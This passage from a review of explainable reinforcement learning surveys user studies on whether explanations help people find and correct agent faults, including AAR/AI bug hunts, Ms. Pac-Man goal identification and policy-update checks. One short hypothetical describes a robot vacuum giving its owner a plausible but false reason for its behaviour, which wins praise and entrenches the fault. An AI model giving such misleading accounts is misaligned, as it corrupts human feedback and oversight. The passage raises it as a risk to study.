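The improvement in reward was small, about 2% of the full range, and it depended on step 5. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the change after naming the feature was −0.017, similar to that in the other conditions. When they applied the special weights in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. The main benefit may therefore have come from the robot having information about what people were attending to, more than from better demonstrations. The robot has this information only if it has directed their attention, so in the other two conditions it would have had to rely on an assumption.

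Naming the feature changed what people demonstrated. Most said they had emphasised it, and they were less consistent about everything else. After watching the robot's attempt, people often misidentified the feature it had trouble with. Some still preferred watching the attempt because it gave them a specific movement to correct.

The feature's name was not always clear enough. When people were told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some moved the mug as far away as possible, while others brought it closer to show a safe working distance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

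The researchers made sure that the robot always named the neglected feature correctly, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify that feature from real people's demonstrations. They also told participants in advance that all four features mattered. Someone who really doesn't care about the laptop should be able to say so, and the researchers propose that the robot ask about this before requesting more demonstrations.

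### When nobody can name the feature

The methods ask different things of the teacher, and each needs someone to prepare something in advance.

| Method | What the agent shows | What the teacher has to do | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPAND | A run | Point at what matters | Input in the form of pictures |
| TAMER with counterfactuals | Its behaviour | Describe a better action or another state | A way to turn the description into the agent's input |
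| Concept bottleneck | A path through a decision tree | Recognise an input that shouldn't be there | Detectors and formulas for all the concepts |
| Counterfactual demonstrations | A failed run and an edited one that succeeds | Demonstrate the task and judge one change | A list of visual concepts and an image editor |
| Reward explanations | The weight of each feature | Judge or compare the weights | Features that the tester understands |
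| Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying | The name of a feature | Demonstrate how to handle it | A list of features and a simulator |

The pilot by Peng and colleagues suggests that people find it hard to come up with the relevant feature themselves. Concept bottlenecks, counterfactual demonstrations and Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying make this easier by showing people a name or an example, but these methods can offer only the features a designer has listed.

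Suppose two black rugs look the same to the teacher, but one absorbs infrared light and the other reflects it. The vacuum turns back at the first and crosses the second. Nobody in the house has a word for the difference, and a designer thinking of colours and shapes may not have listed it. The teacher can remove "colour" from a concept bottleneck, but this will not help, because the rugs are the same colour. A robot using Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying can't ask about a feature that is not on its list, and might ask about another that happens to vary.

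The search for a counterfactual demonstration would at least fail visibly, because no change of colour or shape would make the robot cross. Peng and colleagues allowed for this by including failures whose cause was not among the listed concepts, where the right answer was "none". A designer could learn from such a failure that something is missing from the list, as with the method by Sreedharan and colleagues that reports when the teacher's vocabulary is insufficient. With EXPAND, the teacher doesn't need to name the difference. If the robot had an infrared camera, a teacher could mark the bright and dark patches in its picture without knowing what caused them.

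None of these methods can help if no sensor records the feature. At the glass door, if the teacher disapproves of going through the closed doorway but adds that it would have been right with the doorway open, TAMER receives a bad and a good rating for the same range readings and learns their average. The third term in its loss stays at 1 because a network can't separate identical inputs. Removing the glass from a picture of the room doesn't change the range readings, so the edited run would be the same as the failed one. If the robot asked for more demonstrations, the teacher would still go left on some days and right on others.

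These corrections do not change what Haug and colleagues call the teaching risk, because they affect how the robot uses its observations, not what it can observe. Until someone fits a sensor that detects glass, the teacher can help most by praising the robot when it inches forward to check.

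## Whether explanations help people find faults

A teacher can correct what an agent attends to only after working out what is wrong. Researchers often recommend explanations for this purpose, but their experiments measure four different outcomes:

- predicting what the agent will do next
- describing how it works
- finding a fault
- repairing the fault

People can succeed at predicting an agent's behaviour, describing its rule, recognising a fault or repairing it, and still fail at another. An owner who has watched the robot vacuum for a week can predict that it will turn back at the dark rug, but may wrongly say that it avoids carpets. Another may correctly say that it avoids dark floors but mistake this for sensible caution. Someone who recognises the fault may still repair it badly, by praising the robot for crossing dark surfaces so often that it learns to drive down the stairs.

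### Describing an agent and predicting it

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested how well 124 people who had never taken an AI course could predict and describe an agent's decisions. The participants watched the agent play a strategy game in which it chose which of four objects its tank would attack, 14 times in all. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, a separate forecast for each kind of reward, or both. Everyone predicted each attack before seeing the agent's choice and any explanation for it. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of concepts.

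People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Seeing the reward forecasts made a significant difference overall (p = 0.012), while the effect of the saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The scoring may have favoured the forecasts, because one of the main concepts was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the forecasts showed predicted scores. Of the 46 people who mentioned this concept, 36 had seen the forecasts. Saliency maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, since 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen the maps.

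Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the most useful explanation varied from one decision to the next. At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. At one of these, people with no explanation could reason correctly that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen. At another decision, everyone who had seen only the reward forecasts was wrong.

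The agent also had a fault that nobody had planted. During training it sometimes attacked at random and could hit its own side, so its Q-values included the expected penalties for these accidents. The random attacks stopped after training, but the forecasts still included the penalties. Suppose the agent had acted at random in 10% of training decisions, one of the four objects was always friendly, and hitting it lost the agent 100 points. Each later decision would then have an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.25 × 100 = 2.5 points. With the study's discount of 0.9 per step, the penalties for all later decisions would total 2.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 22.5 points, even if the trained agent never attacked a friend again.

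Only eight of the 124 people pointed out this oversensitivity to penalties, and all eight had seen the reward forecasts. It would have been very hard to find by watching the agent, because the trained agent seemed to attack its own side only when it had no alternative. More people might have found it if the researchers had asked them to look for faults instead of just describing the agent.

### A routine for finding bugs

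*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes the same research group's next attempt. The group suspected that people struggled to understand the earlier agent partly because it had no model of its world. They therefore built an agent that plans ahead in a version of StarCraft II, using a search tree of possible moves and their predicted results. Eleven people saw part of this tree, and 11 others saw only its first level. Those who saw more of the tree made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. Nine of the 48 remarks and four of the 20 reported a bug or found the explanation confusing.

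The researchers also noticed that participants had to invent their own way of using the explanations. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) offers a routine for this, adapted from debriefings that the US Army introduced in the 1970s. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the person then answers four questions: what should happen, what did happen, why it happened, and what they would change. The person uses the agent's explanation when answering the "why" question. After the last decision, the person sums up what they have learned about the agent.

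*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such a routine helps people find bugs. Its 65 participants had played strategy games but had never studied AI. They all saw the same search trees for two decisions by the StarCraft agent. The trees contained ten bugs, all based on the agent's own errors, some of which the researchers had exaggerated. In one, the agent predicted two new immortals, a type of soldier, although its opponent had only one building that could produce them, one at a time. In another, it expected one move to bring almost certain defeat and a very similar move to win.

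Thirty-three people followed the review routine, going through the tree row by row and labelling each problem as they described it. The other 32 could look for problems in any order and answered fewer questions.

| Average per person | With the review routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a bug | 17.9% | 11.6% |

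All three differences were statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues write that people using the routine were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of bugs found was about three times as high with the routine as without it.

Both groups had the same explanations, so the experiment measured the value of the routine, not of the explanations. Participants could also find many of the bugs by checking the tree against the rules of the game, for example by counting soldiers. A tree for the robot at the glass door would show an open doorway and a successful exit, with no such contradiction, so the teacher would have to compare it with the room to find the error.

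Even with the routine, more than four in five reports identified none of the ten bugs. Some of these reports may still have been fair criticisms of the agent's play, because the researchers had told participants that anything they considered a problem counted as one. But if a teacher had turned every report into a correction, most of the corrections would not have addressed a known bug.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a later tool that replays the person's and the agent's views of the same events side by side. A language model answers questions about the agent's decisions. For example, if the agent kept chopping wood when the person already had enough, the person can ask which phase of its decision tree the agent was in.

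### Searching for the cause

*Revealing Neural Network Bias to Non-Experts Through Interactive Counterfactual Examples* (Myers, Freed and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for finding bias in a neural network that scores loan applications. The method resembles the counterfactual pictures for Atari agents, although the network is not a reinforcement learning agent. The tool groups applications that produce similar activity inside the network, then switches the applicant's gender on each one and shows how the scores change. If switching the applicant from a man to a woman lowered a score from 55% to 45%, for example, an approval would become a rejection.

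All six experts who tried the tool concluded that the network was biased. The researchers had told them that their version might be biased or unbiased, but there was only a biased one. Someone who assumed that every network was biased would have reached the same conclusion, so the study cannot show whether the tool helps people distinguish a biased network from a fair one. Two of the experts specialised in AI, and the others were professionals in sociology, user experience and human-computer interaction. The study therefore provides little evidence about the general public, for whom Myers and colleagues designed the tool. One expert also noted that the tool did not show whether the bias came from the data or the network, which someone would need to know to correct it.

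In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) planted a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of this, suggested possible triggers and then used a tool to check them. Eight could search a library of clips by choosing conditions from menus, such as the car's starting lane. The other five watched video summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS.

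Four of the eight who could search ended with the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who could not. The five had started with better guesses. Four of them included the exact trigger, but three of these later dropped it for a vaguer answer. They seem to have lost confidence because they could not search for clips to test their idea. The groups were too small for a reliable comparison, and the menus contained the conditions that made up the trigger. An owner could not find the vacuum's problem this way if the menus had no entry for the floor's colour or reflectivity.

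In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), 70 people tried to work out why an agent had failed to make coffee in a simulated kitchen.

 

All the participants saw a video and four snapshots of the failed run, in which the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. A randomly chosen group of 37 also saw, beside each snapshot, a picture of what the agent would have needed to find there. To make each picture, one model predicts the result of the action the agent should have taken, and a second model works backwards from that result to the state before it.

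Participants had to pick both the right object and the right change from lists of four, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct. The pictures significantly improved people's understanding of the agent. They also increased satisfaction and trust, and reduced mental load. But the researchers had deliberately trained the agent to depend on a fixed layout, so any change to the kitchen could confuse it. They suggest that people could use the pictures to get the behaviour they want by rearranging the room instead of retraining the agent, but the experiment tested only whether people could identify the cause.

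### Confident and wrong

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to work out what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each participant answered four questions using each of four kinds of explanation and stated their confidence in each answer. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

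| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

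Only the videos beat guessing for all four goals. The reward forecasts worked well for the agent trying to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards, but accuracy averaged about 30% for the others. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the picture people thought were important for each goal differed from the parts that mattered to the network. If so, representation mismatch affected how people read the explanation as well as how they would have judged the agent.

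People felt that they understood the sentences almost as well as the videos, but their answers based on the sentences were only slightly better than guesses. When they were "very confident" about such an answer, they were right 21% of the time. The study had no group without explanations, and a video shows the agent's behaviour directly, so the videos' success may be stronger evidence that watching an agent helps than that explaining it does. Towers had also helped to develop the two methods that did best.

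Misplaced confidence can lower the quality of feedback. If a teacher gave feedback only when confident about the agent's goal, then at the rates in this study, 100 sentences would lead to 55 pieces of feedback, 15 based on the right goal and 40 on the wrong one. 100 videos would lead to 68 pieces, 39 based on the right goal and 29 on the wrong one. A teacher who was still unsure after a sentence could have waited and watched for longer.

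A teacher's confidence can also make bad feedback harder to detect. The LUNAA algorithm, for instance, treats hesitation as a sign of unreliable advice, but a persuasive false explanation could stop the teacher from hesitating without correcting the mistake. If the vacuum told its owner that it was avoiding the rug to protect the fibres, the owner might promptly praise it every time, and the vacuum would learn to avoid dark floors even more consistently.

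*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) reports a focus group with practitioners who had used AI-generated reports on why tests failed. They warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion could direct attention to irrelevant causes and keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside. This was their opinion, not a measured effect. However, one of the students using ASQ-IT became more confident in a partly correct answer, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias.

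### Did the feedback help?

A teacher also needs to know whether a correction has improved the agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat studied this with 280 people, who taught an agent to collect coloured balls in a grid with patches of lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and named a better action wherever they disagreed with it. The software then proposed a new policy, picking the one from a pre-trained set that agreed most with the corrections so far.

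A control group received each new policy automatically. The other participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The comparison used the board where they had just given feedback, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board where people had given feedback, but only 65% improved its average over 18 boards. The researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse. Even so, when an update made it worse overall, people who compared the policies on the feedback board chose the better one only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference.

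The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen (average ratings were 4.98 for the feedback board and 4.90 for the contrasting one), so satisfaction ratings did not reveal the problem. Those who saw the feedback board even agreed more strongly that the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. They were probably right about that board, since they were better than the other group at recognising helpful updates there (89.8% against 77.7%).

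This experiment came closer to testing repair than the bug hunts, because people's choices determined which agent they ended up with. The final agents scored 9.77 on average with contrasting boards, 9.02 with random boards and 8.11 in the control group. The control group could not reject bad updates, so the random boards are the fairer comparison. But the agents only switched between finished policies and did not learn from the corrections.

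The software could find the contrasting board only because it had the true reward, which an agent with a human teacher often lacks. Showing the board with the largest difference can also mislead. Suppose a new policy gains 10 points on one board and loses 1 point on each of the other 17. It is worse by 7 points in total, but the demonstration would show the board where it improved.

### Time and mental load

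In the strategy game experiment, showing people both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, so that people who don't need them can ignore them.

People who used the review routine also spent significantly longer on each decision than those who did not. They did not report a significantly higher workload, though 14 of the 65 participants did not finish the workload questionnaire. All participants had to spend between 10 and 40 minutes on each decision. A COACH training session took less than two minutes, so a review of this length would fit better between sessions than during one.

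Retzlaff and colleagues recommend measuring cognitive load when people evaluate or use a finished agent, but do not list it among their measures for the learning phase. For that phase, they suggest measuring how many milliseconds an explanation takes to appear. Speed matters in a live lesson, but a teacher may still need minutes to interpret a map that appears instantly.

### Were the tests fair?

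An explanation may appear not to help because the task is too easy or too hard. At four of the 14 decisions in the strategy game, at least 75% of people predicted correctly without any explanation, which left little room for improvement. Khanna and colleagues exaggerated some of their bugs because participants in a pilot had rarely found them, and no explanation will appear to help if nobody can find the bug. Averages can also hide real effects if an explanation helps with some decisions and hinders with others.

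Participants may also need more practice. Those in the Ms. Pac-Man study took a median of 14 minutes to learn four kinds of explanation and answer all the questions, and several said they were confused. In the study of the review routine, the tutorial alone lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Amitai and colleagues recruited students for their debugging task partly because online workers want to finish quickly.

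Another defence is that researchers sometimes measure the wrong outcome. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats predicting an agent's next action and identifying its goal as separate tests. If Ms. Pac-Man turns left, towards a dot and away from a ghost, a description of the turn may be accurate but not help people tell whether the agent's goal is to eat dots or to survive. Saliency maps were at a similar disadvantage in the Ms. Pac-Man study, because Atrey and colleagues recommend them as a source of hypotheses to test, and the participants had no way to test theirs.

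These are good reasons not to reject a method after one poor result, but they do not explain the overconfidence. People who had too little practice, or an explanation that could not answer the question, should have been unsure. With the saliency maps, participants were confident about nearly half of their answers, and about three quarters of those were wrong.
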